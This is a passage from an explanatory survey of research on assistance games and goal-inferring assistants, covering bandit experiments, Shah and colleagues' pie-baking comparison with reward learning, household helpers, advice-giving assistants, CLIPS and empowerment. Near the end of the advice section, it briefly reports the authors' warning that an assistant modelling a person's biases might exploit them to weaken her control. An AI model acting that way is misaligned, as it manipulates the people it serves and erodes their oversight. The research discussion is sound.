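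A robot that models the human as learning may still not help her if it is wrong about how she learns. The ε-greedy human did better only with the robot trained for her, and a robot trained for the Gittins player left the win-stay-lose-shift human 2.21 points worse off. The robot trained for the ε-greedy human was the most adaptable and helped all four weaker learners. Choosing a human model that works for real people became a major problem for later assistants.

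The results also supported the prediction about information. Across the strategies tested, including more and less random versions of the same strategy, the pair had lower regret when the first five suggestions gave more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Less random learners were generally easier to help.

In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one. The trained robot typically pulled the arms evenly at first, so that the human could learn about them. It then let her choose for a while, and spent the remaining rounds on the arm she seemed to prefer. When Chan and colleagues trained it with a human who already knew how rewarding each arm was, it skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift is less useful in this version, because every signal she sends is also a real pull.

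*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) models a human with a different weakness. She gives losses too much weight and misjudges probabilities, as people do in prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices. The robot sees what kind of reward each pull produces, but not how much it is worth to her. It knows the form of her bias, so it can look for values that explain her choices and then correct for the bias.

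When the riskier arm was better, the human earned an average of 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the robot, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased player. The robot closed only about 12 per cent of that gap, even though it was given the exact size of the bias and correcting it should have helped. The improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the human's caution was an advantage, and the robot reduced her return from 161.4 to 159.2.

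### Chan's view seven years later

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, reviewed it in 2026. He still thought its central idea was good, because people often do have to experience something to know whether they want it. He thought the most important result was the proof that a robot can leave someone stuck with a bad option if it ignores that she is learning. He also gave the paper some credit for using deep reinforcement learning to solve a complicated POMDP, which was unusual at the time. He called the result about a noisily optimal human rather trivial, and thought it was fairly obvious that an informative human could be easier to help than a skilful one. He felt that the bound on information mostly showed that the authors had done serious work.

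Chan's main criticism was that the setting might be too simple to be interesting. The project began in 2017 with a more general game, in which the human could act in a changing world while learning her reward. After the first version of the paper was rejected, partly because most of its experiments used bandits anyway, the team narrowed the paper to bandits. Chan later felt that this had removed much of what made the original idea interesting. The paper also gave little guidance on how to build a model of human learning into a practical system, since the network was trained by trial and error against learners the researchers had programmed. Chan would have replaced most of the theorems with a simple test on data from real people.

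Some of the same researchers had run a related experiment with people. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played a game with six slot machines and 30 pulls. The roles were reversed, so the person named a machine, saw which one an algorithm would choose, and then made the final decision. Two of the algorithms had almost the same regret when they played alone, 22 and 23, but people paired with the first did better than those paired with the second by an average of 6 points. Another algorithm had a regret of 36 alone, yet its partners did about as well as those of the algorithm with a regret of 23. People switched to the algorithm's choice only about once per game, and its suggestions mostly affected what they chose later.

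This supports the idea that a good player is not necessarily a good teammate, although here the algorithm was giving the advice. Pandya and colleagues also found two broad styles of play. Some people explored widely at first and less later, while others explored at a steady rate, and each group tended to do best with an algorithm that explored in a similar way. A robot trained for a single type of learner might therefore serve many people badly. The experiment did not test whether a robot could work out the rewards from people's choices, which the assistive bandit requires.

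Chan wrote that nobody in AI safety had really built on the paper. He thought assistance games had gained little traction because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and the theory had not been very fruitful. By 2022, RLHF had become the standard method, and it doesn't explicitly account for people being unsure what they want.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have continued to study people who are learning their preferences. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) considers users of video and review apps who discover what they like by trying it, while the recommender sees only whether they accept or reject each item. To find the best item with a failure probability of δ, its algorithm needs a number of recommendations that grows at most in proportion to 1/δ, so making failure ten times rarer may take ten times as many recommendations.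 In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), a user's judgement of an item becomes reliable only after she has tried similar items.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's current beliefs about the arms' values, rather than the true values. They argue that without further information, her actions can reveal nothing else about the rewards. If she uses one family of randomised strategies, an observer can calculate exactly how much better she thinks one arm is than another, given the probability of each choice, her initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards. The calculation becomes unreliable once she chooses the same arm almost every time, because many different beliefs would produce nearly the same behaviour.

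Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved guarantees for repeated games. Both results count against Chan's view that assistance games are too hard to solve and no longer fruitful, but in both the human knows what she wants from the start.

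## The 2020 comparison of assistance with reward learning

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020), which Lawrence Chan also co-wrote, returns to a human who knows what she wants. It compares two designs for a robot that helps her. One robot learns her reward function first and then acts on it, while the other learns and helps at the same time. In the paper's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice without knowing which flavour she wants, and it can't reach her because she is at the office. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can only wait. The other robot makes the crust, which is the same for every flavour, and asks about the filling when she gets home.

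In a 2022 interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, first author Rohin Shah said the paper's general idea wasn't new, since Fern and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proposed the models. He and his co-authors wanted to explain what made those models better than the alternatives. The paper won one of four best-paper awards at a 2020 workshop on cooperative AI. Laidlaw and colleagues later cited it, along with the two earlier lines of work, as a source of the framework.

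### Two modules or one policy

Shah describes a reward-learning system as two separate modules:

1. The learning module interacts with the human and produces a guess about her reward function. The guess can be a probability distribution b over the possible reward parameters θ.
2. The control module takes b as given and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

Shah and colleagues call a method active reward learning if its learning module can choose questions to ask the human. Inverse reinforcement learning also counts as reward learning, but it uses demonstrations instead of questions.

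Many deep-learning versions of inverse reinforcement learning produce a single reward function, but Shah points out that they don't have to. The control module can work with a distribution over reward functions. It can also plan cautiously, by choosing the plan that does best in the worst case or at the fifth percentile. But it can't plan to learn more about the reward, because the learning has finished by the time it starts.

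Judging plans cautiously, by their worst case, doesn't help the robot choose a pie. Whichever filling it chooses, Alice may have wanted a different one. If a wrong pie is worth nothing, every plan has a worst-case value of zero, including doing nothing.

An assistive robot uses a single policy for learning and acting, so one plan can include both making a crust and asking a question. The robot learns about θ only when it expects the information to help.

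### The assistance POMDP

To find the best assistive policy, Shah and colleagues hold the human's policy π_H fixed, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP with these parts:

- The hidden state is the pair (s, θ). The robot sees s but never θ.
- The only actions to choose are the robot's own.
- After the robot takes action a^R, the world moves to state s′ with probability Σ π_H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s, a^H, a^R, s′), summed over the human's possible actions a^H. As before, T is the game's transition rule.
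- The robot sees the new state and what the human did.
- The reward is still R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), but the robot doesn't see it.

The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule after each human action, as in the roof example. Spoken answers need no special treatment, because saying "cherry" is also an action. Taking cherries out of the freezer could provide the same kind of evidence.

Asking a question is also an ordinary action. It moves the world to a state where the human's next action depends strongly on θ. The state s has to include the robot's latest question, because otherwise the human's policy π_H couldn't describe an answer to it.

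In the two-player solution, the coordinator had to choose from an enormous number of decision rules. Fixing the human's policy π_H removes that choice, but the resulting robot policy is only a best response to π_H. If Alice never deliberately teaches the robot under π_H, the robot won't expect her to.

### When the two designs are equivalent

Shah and colleagues also proved that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, which they call two-phase communicative assistance. "Communicative" means the human's actions only carry information and don't affect the world. "Two-phase" means all the communication happens before the robot starts acting, so it can't ask anything after that.

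One direction is fairly easy to see. Take any active reward-learning problem and write it as a game in which the world stands still while the robot asks its questions. After the last answer, the human does nothing and the robot gets to work. The robot's belief b then never changes again, so it can replace the unknown reward function with an average:

R_b(s, a^R) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a^R; θ), summed over the possible θ

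A plan's expected reward under b is the same as its reward under R_b, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose the robot's final belief is 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry, and only the right pie earns a reward of 1. The robot can then plan as a separate control module would, treating an apple pie as certain to be worth 0.5, a blueberry pie 0.3 and a cherry pie 0.2, so it bakes the apple pie.

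Conversely, any two-phase communicative problem can be split into a rule for asking and a rule for acting, where the acting rule needs only the belief about θ that results from the asking phase. The split loses no reward as long as the system chooses its questions to maximize the eventual reward. A learning module that only tries to estimate θ as precisely as possible may ask worse questions.

Because of this equivalence, any advantage that assistance has over the best reward learner must come from removing one of the two restrictions, either by letting the robot learn after it has started acting or by letting the human's actions change the world.

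### Making the crust first

The pie example removes the first restriction. Suppose making the crust takes three steps and adding the filling takes one. Alice can answer a question only at step 4. The right pie is worth 0.9ⁿ if the robot finishes it at step n, and the wrong pie is worth nothing. The three flavours are equally likely.

| Robot | Steps 1 to 3 | Step 4 | Finishes at | Expected value |
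|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | makes the crust | asks Alice | step 5 | 0.59 |
| Learner that must ask before acting | waits | asks Alice | step 8 | 0.43 |
| Guesser | makes the crust | adds a random filling | step 4 | 0.22 |

The assistant and the reward learner ask the same question at the same time and bake the same pie. The reward learner loses about 27 per cent of the value only because it wasn't allowed to use the flour until it had finished learning.

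The separation can also make a robot guess too readily. Suppose it starts out 80 per cent sure that Alice wants apple. If the learner can skip the question, baking an apple pie at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 0.52. Waiting for her answer is worth only 0.43, so the learner guesses, and it gets one pie in five wrong. The assistant can still get 0.59 by asking, since the question delays its pie by only one step. The learner does better by guessing once it is more than 66 per cent sure, but the assistant has to be more than 90 per cent sure.

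These gains depend on the delay. If Alice were at home from the start, the learner could ask her at step 1, make the crust in steps 2 to 4 and finish at step 5, just like the assistant. The gains also depend on the assistant having useful work to do that suits every flavour. If it had to mix the fruit into the dough first, it would have to wait as well.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) turns a similar situation into a general model, the delayed specification assistance game. It builds on Shah and colleagues' definition of a communicative game. The assistant has no way of learning about the reward function before time t, and then the human reveals all of it. Until then, the best the assistant can do is maximise:

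(expected reward up to time t) + γᵗ · E[ V_θ(s_t) ]

Here V_θ(s_t) is the most reward the assistant can still earn from state s_t, counted from time t, if the goal turns out to be θ. The average is over all possible goals. The assistant should therefore collect what reward it can while staying able to pursue many different goals later.

In the pie example, t is 4 and the robot receives no reward before then. With a finished crust, any of the three pies is one step away, so the average of V_θ is 0.9. In an untouched kitchen, every pie is four steps away and the average is 0.66. Multiplying each average by 0.9⁴ gives the 0.59 and 0.43 in the table. The formula also penalises some kinds of damage. If the robot made the crust but threw away the blueberries, it could no longer bake one of the three pies and the average would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, so it doesn't need a separate instruction to keep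 them.

### Asking only what matters

A robot that can choose when to ask can also avoid pointless questions. On the TalkRL podcast, Shah imagined a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's reward function. It starts with a sensible question about what time she likes to eat dinner, but later asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars.

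All of these questions are about θ, even the last, because a complete description of what someone wants would cover alien invasions. A person wouldn't ask about an invasion because it is so unlikely. To judge how likely a situation is, the robot has to predict what it will do and encounter, and in a reward-learning system the control module makes those predictions.

A learning module that chooses questions only to reduce its uncertainty can ask a less useful question before a more useful one. If there are eight equally likely hiding places, an answer about where the aliens are hiding provides three bits of information. An answer about three equally likely pie flavours provides about 1.6 bits, so the module would ask about the aliens first.

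A simple fix for part of this problem is to have the learning module score each question by how much the answer is likely to improve the robot's later behaviour. The module would then skip the questions about aliens and ask about the pie. But it would still have to choose all its questions in advance, while an assistant can wait to see which ones become relevant.

The difference adds up when there are many unlikely problems. Suppose a hundred things might go wrong in the kitchen, each with a probability of 1 per cent. Knowing what Alice would want adds 1 to the reward for each problem that happens, and each question subtracts 0.05 because it tries her patience. Asking every question at the start subtracts 5 and adds 1 on average, for a net loss of 4, so the better two-phase plan is to ask nothing and gain nothing. An assistant that asks about each problem when it happens gains 0.95 on average.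 This only works if Alice can still answer then, so a robot that expects to be out of reach has a reason to ask some of the questions early.

### Learning from what the human does

The remaining benefit comes from removing the other restriction, so that the human can work in the kitchen too. In Shah's example, the robot starts with an obvious task, putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, while the human starts collecting the ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. It infers what she wants from her own preparations, without her having to answer a question or give a demonstration.

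A reward learner could use the same evidence. It could watch her bake an entire cake from scratch, infer what she was trying to do, and help the next time, whereas the assistant can help with the cake she is making now. For a task that people do every day, such as making coffee, the delay may mean only one morning without help. It matters much more for something she does once, like building a particular house.

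The robot can often help before it has identified the goal, as it could with the foundation of an unknown house. If the human takes out flour, she might be making a pie or a cake. If people take out flour equally often for both, the robot's belief doesn't change. It can still fetch the mixing bowl, because she will need it either way, but it should leave the rolling pin until she reaches for the apples. Malik and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that a robot in their cooking game could respond to the human's actions instead of waiting until it knew the recipe.

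Shah added that the robot in this example needs to know enough about how the world works, and about what people are likely to want, to be confident that its help is worthwhile. Otherwise, it may see someone take out eggs and flour and not realize that they will need a bowl next.

### Would taking turns be enough?

A reward learning system could alternate between learning and acting, for example by spending ten steps learning the reward, ten acting on it, ten more learning, and so on. Shah said people suggested this so often that he and his co-authors named it interactive reward learning and included it in the paper to show that it doesn't work.

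The pie example suggests a more mixed answer. Suppose the schedule has the control module act during steps 1 to 3, the learning module act at step 4, and the control module resume after that. The control module has no information that Alice will be asked anything, so its best plan is to make the crust and add a random filling at step 4. It makes the crust, the learning module asks Alice at step 4, and the robot finishes the right pie at step 5. The robot scores 0.59, the same as the assistant.

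That was partly luck, because if the first acting phase had lasted one step longer, the robot would have added the random filling and two pies in three would have been wrong.

A small change to the rewards also breaks it, even with the original schedule. Suppose a wrong pie has a value of −1, because it wastes the ingredients. A random filling is right one time in three, so its expected value before discounting is 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3. The control module therefore gains nothing by making a crust, and it does nothing for three steps. It starts the pie after Alice answers and finishes at step 8 with a discounted reward of 0.43. The assistant still makes the crust and gets 0.59, because it can plan to ask Alice before choosing a filling.

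The designers could fix this by making the control module assume that more information is coming. Fern and colleagues' shortcut, which treats the goal as if it will be known after one step, does something like that. With it, the robot makes the crust whether or not a wrong pie carries a penalty. But at step 4 the robot has no reason to ask about the flavour, because the shortcut assumes the flavour is about to become known anyway. If asking reduces the reward even slightly, the robot will keep waiting and never ask.

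An extra rule could fix that too, for example by making the robot ask whenever it has run out of neutral work. For one pie, this would give the same result as solving a POMDP with less computation. But designers of a larger system would have to anticipate each situation in which learning and acting affect each other. If they instead gave the control module a correct model of all its future chances to learn, the module would be solving the assistance problem. Repeated learning can therefore recover much of the benefit in simple cases, but to recover all of it in general, the planner has to take future learning into account.

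### What the comparison leaves out

The paper's main simplification, which Shah acknowledged, is that it describes agents that behave optimally and asks whether people would want that behaviour, without working out how to achieve it in practice. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function that Alice might have and update all of these probabilities whenever she acts. Even 30 independent yes-or-no preferences produce more than a billion possible reward functions.

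Planning is harder still. In the pie example, the robot can prepare the crust, add one of three fillings, or ask. Alice can answer only at step 4, so there are 18,125 different five-step plans, including pointless ones. A computer can easily check them all. If Alice could instead name a flavour or stay silent after every step, a plan would need an action for each of 341 possible histories of her responses. With five actions to choose from each time, that makes about 10²³⁸ plans. Exact methods quickly become impractical as tasks get longer, even though solvers don't list every plan.

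A two-phase system avoids most of this. After it finishes asking questions, it faces an ordinary planning problem with one averaged reward function, for which far better methods exist. The simpler design may perform almost as well on a task with no delay, few surprises and no human present.

By 2022, Shah didn't plan to do more technical research on assistance games. He thought others could usefully look for algorithms that solve them directly, but that this was a less effective use of his own time. He still agreed with the paper's main point and expected to keep pushing for it in projects at DeepMind, where he worked.

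He also distinguished how developers train a system from what the system does afterwards, and his comparison is about the latter. Developers could use human feedback to train a robot that asks all its questions first, or one that makes the crust and asks later. If raters watched whole afternoons of baking and preferred the robot that had a crust ready when Alice came home, training on their ratings would favour assistive behaviour. RLHF as a training method therefore differs from the reward-learning robot in the paper, and the pie example doesn't show that RLHF must produce a worse assistant.

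Laidlaw and colleagues make the stronger proposal that assistance games are an alternative to RLHF for training assistants. Supporting it requires evidence that training in such a game works on problems far larger than the pie-making example, and they looked for that evidence in Minecraft. Their claim that this approach removes incentives for deception needs a separate argument.

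## Assistants that infer goals in small simulated worlds, 2019 to 2024

Researchers also built assistants for tasks between the pie example and the Minecraft house in size. These assistants collected fruit on a grid, set tables in simulated apartments, suggested sights for a day trip and fetched keys. Each design represents the person's possible goals differently, which largely determines how big a task it can handle.

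### Two networks trained together

One way to get a model of the human is to train it alongside the assistant. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two recurrent neural networks as a team. One network, the principal, stands in for the human and receives the goal. The other, the assistant, has to infer it. Both get the same reward, and after training a person can take the principal's place.

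Most of their games use a grid of 25 cells with ten objects of two kinds, such as lemons and plums. The team has ten steps. It gains a point for each object of the target kind and loses a point for each of the other kind. There are only two possible goals, so one bit of information would identify the right one, but the networks have no separate channel for sending it and can only move around the grid or stay still.

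When moving carried no penalty, the principal averaged 4.0 points alone, 4.6 with the assistant, and 4.9 with an assistant that knew the target from the start. Woodward and colleagues then deducted 0.4 points from the team's score each time the principal moved. The principal now scored 1.2 alone, but the pair scored 3.6, of which the assistant earned 3.2. The principal had learned to show the target with very little movement and leave the rest of the work to the assistant. In some games the principal stayed still, and the assistant inferred the target from its lack of movement.

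A kind of questioning also emerged in a smaller game with one object and a view of only the neighbouring cells. The assistant already knew the target in half of the games, so the principal had less reason to volunteer it. When the assistant didn't know the target, it moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then walked until it saw the object, and took one more step towards the object only if the team should collect it. The networks had practised all eight possible layouts, so the result doesn't show that they could ask useful questions in an unfamiliar game.

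Ten people then played a version in which the assistant saw the grid as an image. Each played 20 games with the assistant and 20 without, averaging 4.2 points with help and 3.8 alone. The trained principal averaged 4.6 with help and 3.9 alone, so the assistant helped people a little over half as much. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. In the rest, people averaged 4.7, about as well as the trained principal.

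Coordination therefore transferred to people better than goal inference did. Two networks that practise only with each other can develop habits that an outsider doesn't share. In one game, each pair always started by moving in the same direction, but the direction varied between training runs. This is the same problem as with the red and blue buttons. Woodward and colleagues suggested training each assistant with a population of partners.

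### Helping around a simulated home

Household tasks have many more possible goals. In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) simulated apartments in which a helper, Bob, assists a character called Alice. Her goal is a list of two to eight conditions, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. There are 30 types of condition, covering five household activities. A planning program usually controls Alice, but a person can control her instead.

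Bob watches Alice complete the whole task once, then helps her reach the same goal in a different apartment. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this is reward learning, because Bob does all his learning before he starts to help.

A neural network predicts how many times each of the 30 conditions appears in the goal. On new combinations of conditions, 85 per cent of the conditions it predicted were right, and it found 96 per cent of the true ones. Both figures rose to 99 per cent when it received Alice's actions instead of a series of scenes. Acting on the goal was harder, and planning programs helped Alice more than policies trained by reinforcement learning did. A skilled planner with a randomly chosen goal often undid her work, and its goal conflicted with hers in 40 per cent of episodes.

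Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration, so that the helper had to infer the goal during the task. Their method combines a neural network with a planner:

1. The network compares the apartment's starting state with its current state and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each goal, the planner predicts the person's next 15 steps.
3. After each real action, the helper discards every goal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action. If no goals remain, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 more.
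4. The helper chooses a subgoal that seems likely to be useful and takes the first step towards it.

The value of a subgoal is:

p · max(L_H − L_R, 0) − L_R − 5 · (added disorder)

Here p is the share of the remaining goals that need the subgoal, L_H is the number of steps the person would take to reach it, and L_R is the number the helper would take. The last term penalises moving things away from where they started. Suppose the person would take 40 steps to put a plate on the table and the helper would take 10. If 18 of 20 goals need the plate there, the value is 0.9 × 30 − 10, or 17, before the penalty for disorder. If only four goals need it, the value is −4 and the helper should leave the plate alone.

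The planner's predictions include intermediate steps, so the helper can be useful before it has inferred the whole goal. In one example, the predictions clearly showed that the person needed plates but not which table she was setting, so the helper handed her the plates. In another, the helper had picked up a fork and then inferred that she needed no more forks, so it put the fork back.

Puig and colleagues measured speedup as the number of steps the person needs alone, divided by the number needed with help, minus one. A helper that knew the true goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, or 56 per cent fewer steps. NOPA had the highest speedup of the methods that didn't know the goal, ahead of a helper that acted on the network's single most likely goal and a simple version of empowerment, which looks for help that would suit almost any goal. Considering several possible goals helped most when the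 network had trained on only 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and its proposals were less accurate.

They also ran 40 trials in which ten people took over the main character. The three helpers they tested ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner (p = 0.40). But the comparison covered only ten tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

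### Advice instead of action

An assistant can also avoid undoing a person's work by leaving every action to them. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) tested an assistant that only makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?", so the person can reject a bad one before it does any damage.

A person might also reject a good suggestion. Someone planning a day of sightseeing, for example, may turn down a museum because she has no interest in it, or because she dislikes changing a route she has already drawn up. An assistant that considers only the first explanation will stop suggesting museums. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant therefore keeps a joint belief about the person's reward parameters and biases. Suggesting a similar museum close to her route could help it tell the two explanations apart.

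The human model has two stages. The person first picks an action a of her own, using a version of the Boltzmann rule. She then compares it with the suggested action a′ and switches with probability:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

Q is her own estimate of an action's value, which her biases can distort. With β = 20, she accepts about 88 per cent of suggestions that look better by 0.1 and about 12 per cent of those that look worse by 0.1.

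The assistant chooses its advice with a form of MCTS. Each simulation draws one reward function and one set of biases from the current belief, then simulates how such a person would respond. Different responses lead down different branches of the tree. The value of a suggestion therefore includes what the assistant would learn from the person's response, which Fern and colleagues' shortcut leaves out. In the sightseeing task, the search used 750,000 simulations per decision but looked only two steps ahead.

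The trip-planning task offers 100 sights, each with a location, an entry price, a visiting time and some of 20 topics. The person wants an enjoyable and affordable selection that fits into 12 hours. About half of the 75 simulated people had a bias: they would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 18 interactions, people who received advice had significantly better trips than people whose assistants inferred their preferences and then took over. An advising assistant that could also change the trip itself was ahead after eight interactions. Modelling the bias also helped. Assistants that assumed that everyone or no one had it fell significantly behind after 11 interactions.

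In the second task, the person manages a stock of three products for 50 rounds and tends to overestimate or underestimate demand. De Peuter and Kaski ran it 20 times:

| Kind of help | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Acts for the person, but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Watches ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Gives advice and sometimes acts | 175.0 |
| Only gives advice | 185.5 |
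| Takes over, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

De Peuter and Kaski use the assistant that hands back control to represent the designs of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, though they rebuilt it in their own framework. Advice alone did almost as well as automation with the true reward function, but the person had to make all 50 decisions to get the full benefit. If she could make only a few, she did better with a system that took over immediately and relied on its prior.

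The experiments used only simulated people, who behaved according to the same model that the assistant used to predict them. These simulated people also tended to reject bad advice. Someone who trusts software too much might accept it, and the assistant would then lose much of its safety advantage. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test an assistant with a wrong model of how people decide. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases might exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

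### Combining actions with instructions

People who want help often ask for it, but their requests can be ambiguous. If someone has put three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", she probably wants three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that interprets requests in light of what the person has been doing.

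CLIPS uses inverse planning, which infers a goal by asking what someone would do if she had it. It assumes that she plans for both players, follows her own part, and sometimes describes a few important steps aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS works through the following:

1. A planner computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant.
2. The program lists short commands that she might give to convey part of that plan.
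3. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express each command in the words she used.
4. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to update the goal's probability from both her words and her actions.

For example, suppose she is equally likely to want a yellow gem or a blue one. Her last move has a probability of 0.6 if she wants yellow and 0.4 if she wants blue. Her request has a probability of 0.02 if she wants yellow and 0.005 if she wants blue. The move alone would make yellow 60 per cent likely, and the request alone would make it 80 per cent likely. Together they make it 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.002), or about 86 per cent likely.

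The assistant does not use its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, and it had stood still so far, it could conclude that her goal must require no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems about fetching keys and opening doors, with four possible gems as goals, and 25 household problems with six or twelve possible goals. They compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only actions or only instructions. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, and an assistant that took requests literally. In the table, precision is the share of an assistant's chosen actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that it chose.

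| Method | Probability given to the true goal, key problems | Precision / recall of help, key problems | Probability given to the true goal, household problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | not tested |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Literal interpretation (better version) | does not infer goals | 0.65 / 0.54 | does not infer goals |
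| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.37 | not tested |

Using both actions and instructions as evidence helped. In the key problems, the action-only version took 68 per cent longer than CLIPS to reach the goal, and the instruction-only version took 26 per cent longer. GPT-4V barely beat a uniform guess among the four gems, which would give the true one a probability of 0.25. Its score is weak evidence about what language models can do today, because it received one still picture and no worked examples, and much stronger models have appeared since.

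The 100 human raters watched the key problems and judged what the person wanted and how the assistant should help. CLIPS's answers correlated closely with their average ratings (0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help). But the raters only watched, and the partner CLIPS helped was a simulated human following a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. Someone giving instructions in her own way might be harder to understand.

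CLIPS also can't ask her what she means. It uses the same shortcut as Fern and colleagues, which assigns no value to gathering information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over future beliefs to make clarifying questions worthwhile.

### Why listing every goal stops working

CLIPS stores a probability for every possible goal and plans for each one separately. That is manageable with four gems or twelve household tasks, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect it to break down as the numbers of goals, plans and commands grow. Goals made of several parts multiply especially quickly. The household tasks used to test NOPA show how:

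| Task | Choices that define the goal | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 1 to 3 places, 2 kinds of glass, 2 tables | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | 3 to 7 items of 4 kinds | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | 3 to 7 items of 4 kinds | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | 1 to 3 portions, 2 desserts, 3 locations | 18 |
| Get snacks | no choices | 1 |

If the person does only one of these five tasks, there are 661 possible goals. If she wants all five done in one evening, the goals for each task combine in more than 21 million ways. An assistant that needed one second to plan for each goal would take 11 minutes to consider the 661 goals and about eight months to consider all the combinations, and it would have to revise its plans whenever she moved.

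Sampling avoids listing every possible goal, but the samples may leave out the true one. In the sightseeing task, a person may or may not be interested in each of 20 topics, which gives about a million combinations before counting her budget. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant represented its belief with 1,024 samples and never replaced them. Given how they generated the simulated people, the chance that at least one sample matched a person on all 20 topics was about 2 per cent. The advice was still useful because the assistant can recommend many of the right sights based on a partly correct sample. Late in the task, though, the assistant had become fairly certain of reward parameters that were still quite inaccurate.

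NOPA counts how many of its 20 proposals share each subgoal, so it can use a proposal that is right about the plates even if it has the wrong number of forks. The network in Watch-And-Help goes further by predicting each condition separately, which let it recognise combinations it had never seen.

An assistant that predicts each part of a goal without considering the others can make contradictory predictions. In NOPA's table-setting tasks, the person wants equal numbers of plates, forks and glasses. An assistant that picked each number from one to three at random would get a matching set only one time in nine. A network can learn to predict three forks when there are three plates, but only from enough examples.

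A building plan has far more parts than a table setting. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has about 10^400 possible houses, which is the number of ways to fill 400 positions with ten kinds of block. If an assistant sampled 1,024 of these houses at random, all would almost certainly be wrong in many places. The assistant instead has to predict the parts of the house from what the person has built so far, and plan using predictions that may be wrong.

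## Helping without inferring the goal: empowerment

The assistants in the last section all had to represent what a person might want, which became harder as the number of possible goals grew. Another approach ignores the goal and tries to give the person more control over what happens next. If heavy boxes trap someone in a corner, an assistant can move the boxes without knowing where the person wants to go.

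### Measuring control

Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can influence later states of the world. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 using channel capacity, which in information theory is the most information that a communication channel can carry. Here, the world is the channel. A sequence of actions A goes in, and the state S_T comes out T steps later. The empowerment of someone in state s is:

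E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), over all ways of choosing the actions

The term I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions provide about the later state. If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about. Four reachable states give 2 bits, and one gives 0, however many buttons she can press.

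A person has less empowerment when the outcomes of her actions are partly random. Suppose she can press one of two switches, and each lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp the rest of the time. Reliable switches would give her 1 bit of empowerment, but these give her about 0.53. If each switch lit a lamp at random, she would have 0 bits, even though both lamps would still sometimes come on.

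### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used empowerment to train assistants. In its opening example, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal wrongly guesses B and opens that door, while one that maximizes her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

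Their assistant learns by reinforcement learning with an augmented reward:

R = R_original + c_emp · E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c_emp sets how much that estimate counts.

In a small grid, the assistant can estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and counting the distinct end states. In a continuous world, almost every end state is different, so counting them is useless. Du and colleagues replaced the count with the variance of the end states, which is quick enough to calculate while a person is playing.

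This proxy can rank situations differently from true empowerment. Someone who can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment, and her end positions have a variance of 25. Someone who can reach all 11 whole-number positions from 0 to 10 has about 3.5 bits, but a variance of only 10. Random disturbances also increase the variance without increasing control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes similar noise in every state.

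The first test of the method used a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person, who walked greedily towards her goal once she could move. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

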